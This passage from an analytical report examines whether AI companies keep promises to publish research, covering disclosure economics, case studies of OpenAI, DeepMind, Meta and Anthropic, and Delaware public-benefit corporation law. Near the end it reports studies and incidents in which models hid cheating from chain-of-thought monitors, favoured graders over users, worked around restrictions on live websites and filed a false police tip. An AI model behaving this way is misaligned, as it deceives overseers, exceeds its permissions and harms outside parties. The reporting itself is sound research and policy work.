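The best evidence on C covers American manufacturing in general. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, studied 3,807 listed firms and about 800,000 scientific publications from 1980 to 2015. They measured a firm's use of its own science by how often its patents cited its papers, and rivals' use by how often rivals' patents cited them, giving more weight to rivals that sold similar products. Firms published more when they used their own science and less when rivals used it. Rivals' use was also associated with a lower stock market value for the publishing firm. If firms published mainly to advertise their quality, citations by rivals should have raised their value.

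A firm and its rivals might both be responding to the same promising field, which would distort the comparison. Arora and colleagues therefore used differences in states' tax credits for research, which change how much rivals patent without changing how promising a field is. This made the estimated deterrent effect larger. On those estimates, about 0.64 extra citations from a firm's own patents offset one extra citation from a rival's, so a company can tolerate much copying if it also profits from the research. Their example of both effects is Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Apple, Microsoft and others used its discoveries, but Xerox earned enough from the laser printer to recoup its investment for a time.

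Arora and colleagues don't claim to have shown cause and effect. More importantly for publication promises, they counted only published papers, so their data can't distinguish a firm that stopped doing research from one that continued in secret. The data also don't show what happens when a firm has promised to publish. The study supports the assumption that C rises when rivals can use a paper, which suggests that safety methods that also improve products will be the hardest to get released. It can't be used to estimate how many papers AI companies withhold.

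Counts of AI papers are no better for that purpose, and they show different trends. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the industry-funded share of AI papers rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020, then fell by a relative 14%. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of empirical papers with an industry author at five conferences has also declined since peaking between 2018 and 2021. But *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), which counts preprints, found that the number of AI papers written entirely by industry authors roughly doubled between 2023 and 2024 and grew by another 20% in 2025.

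These findings are compatible. Industry's share can fall while its output grows, if universities' output grows faster, and companies may care less about conferences now that they can get attention without them. The kind of papers companies publish may be more informative than the number. In the conference data, the remaining industry papers document their methods more fully than earlier ones did, and *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* suggests that they may be essentially academic work. We would expect this if companies were still releasing the papers with a low C and holding back the rest, but it would also fit a general improvement in standards.

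### Researchers' leverage through hiring and exit

B depends largely on how much researchers care about publishing. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) studied biologists finishing postdoctoral posts who had more than one job offer. It compared the offers each person received, because the best scientists tend to get both more freedom and more money, which would distort a comparison between people. Employers who let researchers pursue and publish their own work offered less pay. The result held among non-academic jobs alone, but it disappeared when salaries were compared across people instead. An employer can therefore save on salaries by being open. It is uncertain how much of the saving comes from publishing, because the same employers also let scientists choose their own topics, which the biologists may have valued more.

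Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, asked more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering to weigh publishing against pay. Some would not give up publishing at almost any price, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay. Candidates who rated their own ability highly, or who trained at top institutions, wanted more money to give up publishing, and they also wanted higher pay in jobs that allowed it. AI companies compete hardest for researchers like these, so B may be large for a few star hires and close to zero for many of their colleagues.

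*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by the firm Zeki Data of 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. DeepMind made 49% of such hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6% in 2025–26. Worldwide, the number of people it hired for each one who left fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with tighter publication rules, including a six-month embargo on some papers, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened the lab's appeal.

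The evidence doesn't support attributing many of these departures to publishing limits. Current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons, including cash offers from rivals, the prospect of shares in companies about to go public, low morale and the lab's turn towards products. Fortune (2026) also reported that workers felt pressure as activity moved to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, though Google disputed that power was shifting there. The destinations also weaken the publishing explanation. Of those who left in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, and researchers at both Meta and OpenAI have complained of publication limits. Zeki used public information, which may miss people, and didn't record why anyone left.

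Unlike anyone else who might punish a company for secrecy, its researchers know which papers it has blocked. For an outsider p may be 0.3, but it is 1 for researchers whose paper was blocked. If their anger is certain to cause the company a loss of 3, through departures and harder recruitment, that equals the whole expected penalty from outsiders. In the example, it raises the reasons to publish from 5 to 8, just enough for the company to publish the expensive paper.

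But a company can satisfy the researchers with the most leverage one at a time. Carlini, who left DeepMind partly over publishing, got assurances from Anthropic that he thought others might not get. A lab can let a few prominent researchers publish freely, or pay them enough not to mind restrictions, and still block their colleagues' papers. Researchers who leave protect publishing in general only if they insist on a rule that covers everyone, and those with the most bargaining power have the least personal need for one.

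### What outsiders can infer from silence

Perhaps outsiders can assume the worst whenever a company is silent, so they don't need to catch it withholding a paper. In 1981 the economists Grossman and Milgrom each analysed what happens when people can withhold information but can't lie about it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this approach with cheap talk, in which the sender can lie freely. Grossman and Milgrom's approach suits research quite well, since a company would find it harder to fake a checkable paper than to withhold one.

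Suppose many companies have each tested their model's safety, and scores from 0 to 100 are equally likely. If every company kept quiet, outsiders would assume an average score of 50, so any company that scored above 50 would publish. Outsiders would then assume that the silent companies averaged 25, and those above 25 would publish too. This would continue until only the companies with the worst scores stayed silent, and silence was as damaging as a score of 0. If this process, which economists call unravelling, worked reliably, promises to publish would be unnecessary.

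One reason some companies stay silent is that publishing is expensive. If releasing a result costs a company the equivalent of 10 points, companies that score below 20 do better to keep quiet. Outsiders can't tell whether a silent company has a terrible result or a mediocre one that it didn't think worth the expense. Verrecchia analysed this case in 1983.

Dye's explanation, from 1985, is the more important one for AI research. Unravelling requires outsiders to know that a result exists. Suppose they think there is only an even chance that a given company ran the test. A silent company may then be hiding a bad score or may never have run the test. Outsiders estimate its score at about 41, which averages the 50 they would expect of an untested model with the lower scores of companies that are hiding results. Any company that scored below 41 gains by saying nothing, so the worst 41% of results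 are never published. If outsiders are 90% sure that each company ran the test, companies hide only scores below 24, and if outsiders are 99% sure, companies hide only scores below 9.

Outsiders can therefore make withholding a paper much more damaging to a company without reading it, as long as they know it exists. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that researchers who can't safely release a result register that it exists and why they have restricted it, then release the material once the risks have fallen or someone has found a way to reduce them. The public log in the redrafted clause would work similarly. Neither would help if a company left studies out, so someone would still have to check that the list was complete.

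A company may not report a problem even when outsiders know about it. In February 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat found that it sometimes became deceptive or aggressive, and this became widely known in the field. Microsoft never published a report on the incident, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). Outsiders could assume the worst, but Microsoft presumably thought their assumptions would do it less harm than a detailed account. It had not yet made the White House commitments, so it wasn't breaking that promise.

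Companies can also publish only part of what they know, which is harder to spot than silence because a reader who sees a long model card may not think to ask which tests are missing. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) notes that AI suppliers can highlight favourable benchmarks in their model cards and under-report limitations and safety risks. In an earlier example, when food companies could choose whether to print nutritional information, the makers of healthier products tended to do so and the others often didn't.

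### Whether promises matter without enforcement

A promise can plausibly change behaviour even if no one can enforce it, because it gives people a norm to appeal to. A company that shelves a paper after promising to publish has broken its word rather than made an ordinary business decision, so R is small but positive instead of zero. A promise also helps employees who already favour openness, because they can quote it to a manager who wants to block a paper. Wildeford adds that lawmakers need evidence that a practice is workable before they require it, and that companies supply this evidence when they try the practice voluntarily.

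At the Seoul summit, companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. Wildeford, writing from Paris, listed new or updated frameworks from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42. Nobody could have fined them for missing the deadline. In the model, p was close to 1, because anyone could look for the document, and C was low, because a framework describes a policy and gives rivals little they can use. This is good evidence that companies will keep visible promises that they lose little by keeping, but it is very weak evidence about whether they would publish a valuable paper that nobody outside knows about.

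Google's promise on weapons was a harder test of norms and internal advocates. In 2018, after employees protested against a military project, Google said that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. In 2021 it took on Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel that Wildeford reads as a first step back towards national security work, and it later dismissed employees who protested. In early 2025 it removed the promise, citing competition and geopolitics. Here p was 1, since the change was public, and some employees were willing to risk their jobs to oppose the company. Those conditions were enough to win the promise but not to keep it once the business at stake had grown. The promise may have delayed the change by some years, which would be a real effect. But researchers trying to get a paper out have less leverage than those employees did, because they often can't tell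 the public what the company is withholding.

The evidence so far doesn't support the argument about later law either. If the White House commitments of 2023 had become a baseline, the next agreement would probably have kept their promise of public reports and added to it, but the accord of September 2026 contains no promise to publish. Legislators may still use the 2023 text, which would save them some drafting, but its promise to publish covers reports on new models, not safety research.

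## Cases in which stated openness was narrowed or kept

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic have each narrowed a policy or practice of openness that outsiders had come to rely on. In each case it helps to ask what the company had promised, what it changed and what reason it gave. It is harder to establish whether the motive was commercial, and whether the company broke a promise or only ended a practice it had never promised to continue.

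### OpenAI's early plan to share less

OpenAI's founders said at its launch in late 2015 that they would strongly encourage researchers to publish. Within weeks one of them, Ilya Sutskever, later its chief scientist, was explaining in private why this should not last. Internal Tech Emails reproduces a thread from 2 January 2016 in which Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, linked to an essay on whether AI should be open and asked for counter-arguments. Sutskever summarised the essay's argument that if AI improved very suddenly, and a safe system were harder to build than an unsafe one, a lab that shared everything would be helping anyone unscrupulous who had enough hardware.

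Sutskever largely accepted this. As OpenAI got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He called sharing everything "definitely the right strategy" for the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes", in the rest of the sentence, which VentureBeat quotes. Elon Musk, another founder, replied "Yup".

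OpenAI (2024) made the exchange public in March 2024 in response to a lawsuit from Musk. In the main text of its post, the company cut the quotation off before the words about recruitment.

OpenAI was a nonprofit with nothing to sell in 2016, so the motive was commercial only in the loose sense that labs compete for researchers. The plan didn't break a promise, because the launch statement didn't say how long researchers would be encouraged to publish. But the email bears on how credible the statement was. Someone who joined OpenAI in 2016 because it published its work couldn't have known that two founders expected it to publish less. OpenAI announced that expectation in its 2018 Charter, so people who joined later could have known.

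OpenAI posted the email to show that it had been consistent. The email does show that, but it also makes the launch statement look partly like a recruiting device. However, one email and a one-word reply are weak evidence of what the other founders thought, and OpenAI chose them from its own files while it was being sued.

### GPT-2 and a promise with a date

OpenAI first acted on the Charter's forecast in February 2019, when it announced the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It released a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but held back the full model's weights, training code and dataset because it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk. It quoted the Charter's sentence on safety concerns to justify this. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the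 decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model.

OpenAI then promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months, a kind of promise that the Charter lacks. In May it released a larger version with 345 million weights, shared two bigger ones with selected partners, and promised a fuller analysis at six months. It published that follow-up in August with a technical report, and planned to release the full model within a few months unless partners' findings or misuse of the latest version changed its mind. In November it released the full model with its code and weights.

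The evidence OpenAI had gathered by then was mixed. People surveyed by its partners at Cornell University rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest model, so releasing the full model added little risk on that measure. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on by itself. Still, OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

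A commercial motive for OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 is hard to find. OpenAI published the paper immediately and gave the model away nine months later, which a company protecting a product would be unlikely to do. It may have wanted attention, since by its own later account it had realised in 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

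OpenAI kept its promise, which was easy to keep. The promise required only a discussion by a set date, and anyone could check whether it happened. OpenAI went further than it had promised by releasing the model.

### GPT-4 and competition as a stated reason

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) is long but leaves out most of how the company built the model. It describes GPT-4 as a transformer trained on public and licensed data and then adjusted using human feedback. It gives "no further details" about the model's size, hardware, computing power, dataset or training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications".

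In an interview for *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’* (Kahn, 2023), Sutskever said the secrecy was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment", and that OpenAI did not want rivals to replicate its work quickly. He expected safety to become an important reason later, as models grew more capable. Outsiders usually have to infer a commercial motive, but Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, stated this one on the record.

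Whether OpenAI broke a promise depends on which of its statements still applied. In its Charter, OpenAI had given safety and security as its reasons for expecting to publish less, and had not mentioned competition. OpenAI could answer that this was a forecast, and that predicting one cause doesn't rule out others. Its early mission page is harder to explain away, because OpenAI said there that it would "not keep information private for private benefit", and hiding the methods behind a paid product from competitors is a fairly plain case of doing so. OpenAI probably broke that promise if it was still in force in 2023, five years after the Charter. That depends on whether a promise lasts until the company openly withdraws it or lapses when the company stops displaying it.

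Some critics thought the secrecy could make AI less safe because it would be harder to develop safeguards against the threats that systems like GPT-4 pose, according to an article from The Verge that downes.ca reproduces. OpenAI had published a system card on the model's risks, but the training method it withheld included safety work. One of its researchers told Kahn that the company had spent about six months adjusting the model to be both safer and easier to use.

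OpenAI also said it planned to give further technical details to outside parties, who would advise it on weighing competition and safety against "the scientific value of further transparency". It did not name the parties or set a date. Outsiders had no practical way to check this promise, unlike the one OpenAI made with GPT-2.

### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025, frustrated with limits on what his team could publish. According to eWeek, which drew on reporting by WIRED, he wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one colleague also left. WIRED's anonymous sources said that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on harms such as job losses, and preferred positive findings. One recent report estimated that AI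 saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal message that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that because it puts AI into the world, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". This could mean that OpenAI should work on the problems as well as describe them, or that it should describe them less. Publicly, OpenAI denied suppressing anything. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said that it had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024. That could be true even if Cunningham was right, because a growing team can publish more papers and still withhold unfavorable ones.

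The reporting line somewhat supports the complaint. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* notes that Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, who is known for political damage control. An executive responsible for the company's public standing therefore also oversaw research on whether its products put people out of work, though this doesn't show that Lehane blocked a paper.

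A year earlier, when Miles Brundage left in October 2024, OpenAI had disbanded the AGI Readiness team he led and reassigned its economic researchers, Fortune (2024) reported. Brundage wrote that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about because OpenAI had become so prominent and people reviewed its output from so many angles. Such pressures can lead a company to publish less without anyone deciding that it should.

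OpenAI has since published on the disputed subject. Its *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) covers 921 occupations and 148 million American jobs, and identifies which occupations face automation, reorganisation, growth or little change. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, reported that demand for freelance work was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. The strongest version of the complaint, that OpenAI refuses to discuss job losses, looks wrong, at least for 2026, because the company published a list of jobs at risk.

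A weaker claim, that OpenAI softened its findings, could still be right. OpenAI filed the April report under "Global Affairs" on its website and introduced it by arguing that AI can take over many of an occupation's tasks without eliminating the occupation. This argument is respectable economics, and it also suits OpenAI. Outsiders would need to see the unpublished drafts to know whether the company had softened the findings.

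OpenAI had made no specific promise about economic research. The closest it came was predicting in its Charter that sharing policy research would become more important. If Cunningham's account is right, OpenAI abandoned its usual practice and fell short of what that prediction had led people to expect.

### Google DeepMind's embargo

In 2018, Google published principles in which it ruled out AI for weapons and said it would share AI knowledge responsibly, including by publishing research. That promise is very loose. DeepMind's reputation for openness rested much more on the papers it had published.

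The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had become more restrictive about publishing research, citing seven current and former research scientists. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the article at length. DeepMind had introduced tougher vetting, with researchers often having to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing, and it held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Three former researchers said the lab was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit, or results that made its Gemini model look bad. A current researcher could not imagine Google releasing the transformer papers today.

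According to Nolan, DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the field. Someone close to the lab told the Financial Times that DeepMind did not block papers on security vulnerabilities and routinely published them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaw.

Google's six-month embargo is easier to defend than its reluctance to publish unflattering results. The embargo gives Google a limited head start, and readers still get the paper, though it may be out of date by then because the field moves quickly. Shelving a comparison that Gemini loses protects Google's reputation with customers rather than an invention, and those customers are the people who most need to know if a rival's model is safer.

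DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. The Financial Times' source said that the lab worried about seeming to engage in hostile tit-for-tat. A desire to beat OpenAI would not by itself explain the decision, since the paper would have embarrassed OpenAI. If every lab reasons this way, none will publish flaws in the others' models. That would amount to a conditional agreement between rivals, which would not need to be written down. Agreements of this kind could support openness, but this one would discourage publication.

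Some of the criticism went beyond the evidence. In The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, whose company builds AI tools for scientific research, found it hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something as important as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, so readily under the new rules. But the reported embargo covered generative AI, where Google competes directly for customers. Google has less to lose by publishing protein science.

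In August 2026 Google moved its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into global affairs, which raised fears about the team's independence and its access to the lab's work, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. OpenAI's economists had similarly reported to executives who manage the company's external relations.

The other change concerned agreements DeepMind staff had signed not to disparage the company, even after leaving. In November 2026, the Washington Post reported that employees were petitioning Google to remove these terms so that they could discuss the risks of AI in public. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens took part in an internal discussion of the clause. Google said it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and did not plan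 to enforce the agreement against people who had left. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* adds that the company had begun removing the clause from new contracts but had not updated existing ones. One employee argued that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was to intimidate people.

A non-disparagement clause discourages people who know about a blocked paper from complaining about it, so outsiders are less likely to find out. Google removed the clause from new contracts only, so the change frees new staff, who have seen the least, and not existing staff.

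The evidence of a commercial motive at DeepMind is strong, although most of it comes from anonymous researchers. There is little evidence that Google broke a promise to publish research, because it had promised so little. Sixty British lawmakers did accuse it of violating its commitments, but over a safety report on a new model rather than the publication of research, as Nolan reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025).

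### Meta's turn away from open models

Meta had gone further than its main American rivals in releasing model weights. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the policy sound permanent in his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, where he wrote that Meta was committed to open-source AI. He gave a public-spirited reason and a business one. Because Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, giving them away would not undercut its revenue as it would for closed developers.

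That reason made the commitment more believable at the time, because it showed how Meta could afford to keep it. It also made the commitment conditional on Meta's business model, though Zuckerberg did not put it that way. If Meta came to depend on keeping its best models to itself, that reason would no longer apply.

A year later, in *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that very capable AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. This exception wasn't new, since he had said in interviews before the 2024 essay that Meta might stop if a model became too dangerous to release. In 2026 Meta kept the weights of its flagship models, the Muse series, closed. Zuckerberg's earlier statements had prepared readers for a decision based on safety, but Meta was also spending heavily to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell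 access to closed models. The timing suggests that competition may have played a part, but it can't show which reason weighed more.

Meta came closer than DeepMind to breaking a promise, because it had said it was committed to open source. But Zuckerberg never specified which models the commitment covered or how long it would last, so Meta could release smaller models and say it was still committed. Closing its models did not require Meta to publish fewer papers, though the extra review at its Fundamental AI Research lab suggests it was becoming more cautious about papers too.

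### Anthropic's rewritten policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was mainly a promise about conduct. In the first version, published in 2023, the company committed to pause training or delay releasing models if their capabilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle. In February 2026, it published a third version, which dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what other developers did. This version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

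In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish more. It said it would release risk reports every three to six months on the dangers of its models and how well its safeguards address them, and publish a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of its plans for improving those safeguards. Outside reviewers would examine the risk reports in some circumstances. Anthropic replaced a promise that would have been extremely hard to keep with promises that are easier to keep and easier to check, because outsiders can see whether a report has appeared within six months, while they might never have agreed on whether capabilities had outrun safety measures.

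Anthropic may redact the public version of its risk report, and readers can't see what it leaves out. The policy requires the company to report on risk, but not to publish the research behind the report. The roadmap is also a statement of intentions, which the company can revise.

Anthropic said that governments had been slow to act and that one company might find some of the original requirements impossible to meet alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. That reason is partly commercial, but it is also a safety argument if one thinks, as Anthropic always has, that the most careful developer should stay at the front. However, the same argument would justify dropping almost any burdensome promise, including one to publish research.

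Anthropic announced and explained the change, so it is more accurate to say that it withdrew its promise to pause than that it broke it. For someone who had relied on that promise, the practical difference is small. The revision also affects how far people can rely on the new publishing promises, since Anthropic can rewrite them by the same procedure.

### Findings that companies published against their interest

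OpenAI and Anthropic have also published findings that made them look bad or helped their rivals. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, which described a model that cheated on coding tasks during training and often revealed this in its written reasoning. When they penalised it for thinking about cheating, it went on cheating but learned to hide its intentions. They advised other developers against applying that sort of pressure, a warning any rival could use without repeating the experiment.

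In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and both published the results. Each company gave up some control by letting a competitor describe its weaknesses. This contrasts with the tit-for-tat that DeepMind's researchers described, and suggests that rivals can criticise each other openly if they agree to in advance.

Joint work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, was more awkward for OpenAI. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues studied whether reinforcement learning, which trains models towards answers that a grader scores highly, teaches them to please the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers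 wanted another. The later versions sided with the grader more often.

OpenAI reported that a standard part of its own training could teach models to prioritize their score over the people they are meant to serve. It could have withheld this finding without breaking any promise. Its choice of training run made the finding less embarrassing, because OpenAI could say that the models it sells have had safety training.

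A second OpenAI study raises doubts about a safeguard that several labs use. Developers often check what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that the ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. This implies that the check may become less useful as models get better. The finding is unwelcome for OpenAI, but its competitors have the same problem, so publishing it put the company at little disadvantage.

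Anthropic took a larger risk with its reputation on 9 October 2026, when it disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. US government agencies ran some of the sites. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

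In one case from July, a Claude model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". The disclosure is less impressive because of that delay and because other people held some of the evidence. The police could in principle have traced the tip themselves, so the incident might have become public even if Anthropic had said nothing. Still, the report covered other incidents too, and Anthropic published it even though it could expect criticism.

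These publications are evidence that companies sometimes release unflattering research. They are consistent with the view that companies publish when doing so puts them at little disadvantage to rivals, since most of the findings concern problems that every leading lab shares, and none would help a competitor build a more capable model.

Safety methods that also improve products are a harder test of openness. OpenAI published one in early 2022, in a detailed paper on training language models to follow instructions using human feedback. Kahn notes that the technique was part of what made ChatGPT so engaging. But OpenAI published it before ChatGPT's success made clear how much such a method could be worth, and a year later it withheld GPT-4's training method.

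### The cases side by side

| Case | What the company had promised | What it did | Reason it gave | Evidence of commercial motive | Broken promise or ended habit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's email, 2016 | To encourage publishing | Planned privately to share less later | Safety | Weak, apart from recruitment | Neither, but the launch statement looks less credible |
| GPT-2, 2019 | To discuss its strategy again in six months | Delayed the full model for nine months | Misuse | Weak | Promise kept |
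| GPT-4, 2023 | In an early statement, not to keep information private for private benefit | Withheld its methods | Competition and safety | Strong, from its chief scientist | Broken promise, if the early statement still applied |
| OpenAI's economists, 2025 | Nothing specific | Allegedly held back negative findings | Denies suppression | Moderate, mostly from former staff and anonymous sources | Ended habit, if the allegation is right |
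| Google DeepMind, 2025 | To share knowledge "responsibly" | Tightened vetting and delayed some papers | Preserving its teams' ability to contribute | Strong, but anonymous | Ended habit |
| Meta, 2025–26 | Commitment to open-source AI, with no models specified | Closed its flagship models | Safety | Moderate, mostly from timing | Vague promise abandoned for its best models |
| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | To pause if safety measures fell behind | Replaced the promise with regular reports | Inaction by governments and other developers | Moderate, since it cited competitors | Promise openly withdrawn |
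| OpenAI's reward-seeking and monitorability studies, 2026 | Nothing that covered these findings | Published them | Not needed | Points the other way | Went beyond its promises |
| Anthropic's report on Claude, 2026 | Nothing that clearly required this report | Published it after a delay | Not needed | Points the other way | Went beyond its promises |

Counting the cases listed here would make the companies look more open than they are, because the list includes a much larger share of the unflattering findings they published than of the ones they withheld. Anyone can find a published paper, but a withheld one becomes known only if someone leaks it, resigns over it or produces it in court.

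News coverage also creates a bias in the other direction, because reporters write about papers that companies block and seldom about those they approve without fuss. Anyone who relied on it would think that companies normally block papers. The cases here come from four prominent companies that reporters follow closely and that had said enough about openness for people to hold them to it. A developer that never promised anything and whose staff never talk would not appear.

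Contracts also distort comparisons between companies. If DeepMind's staff fear a non-disparagement clause and another lab's staff don't, the other lab may draw more complaints even if it blocks fewer papers. Suppose two labs have each published 60 safety studies, and former staff at each have described two that managers blocked. Their public records would look the same even if the first lab had completed 65 studies and published 92% of them, while the second had completed 100 and published 60%.

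## Public-benefit corporations and the legal charter

A company can write its promise to publish into its certificate of incorporation, which is legally binding, so that the promise still holds if its leaders change their minds. OpenAI Group PBC and Anthropic PBC, both Delaware public-benefit corporations, already use their certificates to state a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside stockholders' returns. Delaware's statute determines whether that duty helps anyone who wants to see a withheld paper.

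### What Delaware requires

Under § 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. The benefit can be any positive effect, or reduction in negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. Scientific, technological and educational effects all count, so an AI company could name the publication of safety research. It could also name a benefit too broad for anyone to tell whether the company had promoted it.

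Under § 365 of Delaware's corporation law, directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit stated in the company's charter. The law sets no weights for these, so a board that nearly always favours stockholders and one that often favours the public can both claim to have balanced the three.

Directors also get strong protection. A decision about the balance satisfies their duties to the company and its stockholders if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and chose something "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition is met if any sensible person could have agreed with the decision, even if a judge thinks it struck a poor balance. Owning stock doesn't in itself give a director a conflict over the balance, so a director with a fortune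 in company shares can usually vote to withhold a paper that would lower the share price. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, a failure to balance by directors without a conflict also doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith under two other provisions, which let a company shield its directors from paying damages and cover their legal costs.

Section 366 requires the company to give stockholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must include the board's objectives for promoting the benefit, the standards the board chose for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. An AI company could use the statement to report what share of its safety studies it had published. But the board picks the standards, so it could choose to count users or medical discoveries instead. The company doesn't have to make the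 statement public, though one sent to thousands of stockholders is unlikely to stay private.

### Who can sue, and how much stock they need

Only stockholders can sue a PBC's board for failing to balance the interests the law requires it to consider, and under § 367 they need a large holding. Directors owe no duty to other people on account of their interest in the public benefit. A university researcher who needs a finding, a rival lab, a customer, or the scientist who wrote the paper can't bring this claim unless they own enough stock. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and several advocates, likewise says that only stockholders would have recourse if an ordinary PBC grossly disregarded its mission.

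The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Since 2% is the lower threshold only for companies worth less than $100 million, a stock-market listing would reduce the requirement for a large AI company to $2 million in shares.

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. OpenAI hasn't listed its shares. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put its value at $852 billion, and Kitson's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026) reports that its president, Greg Brockman, expects it to be ready for an offering in 2027. The table's figures for Anthropic come from Inquisitr's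 *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). All the 2% figures are approximate because published valuations may include shares that the company hasn't yet issued.

| Company | Value | 2% of the shares | Smallest holding that allows a suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted company, for illustration | $800 billion | $16 billion | $16 billion |
| OpenAI, unlisted | $852 billion | $17 billion | $17 billion |
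| Anthropic in May 2026, unlisted | $965 billion | $19 billion | $19 billion |
| Anthropic at its offering price, November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $30 billion | $2 million |

Listing cut the holding that Anthropic's stockholders need in order to sue by a factor of nearly 10,000, to $2 million. That is about 20,600 shares at the first day's closing price of just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). A hundred people with about $20,000 each could sue together. Some employees could do the same if they own shares, not just options. An employee whose paper the company blocked would be an unusually well-informed plaintiff, but would risk their career by suing.

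At OpenAI, very few stockholders could meet the 2% test. Its nonprofit parent could, since it held 26% when the company restructured in October 2025, but almost all of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. A few of the largest outside investors may qualify too, but an investor with $17 billion in OpenAI has an obvious reason not to make the company give its research away.

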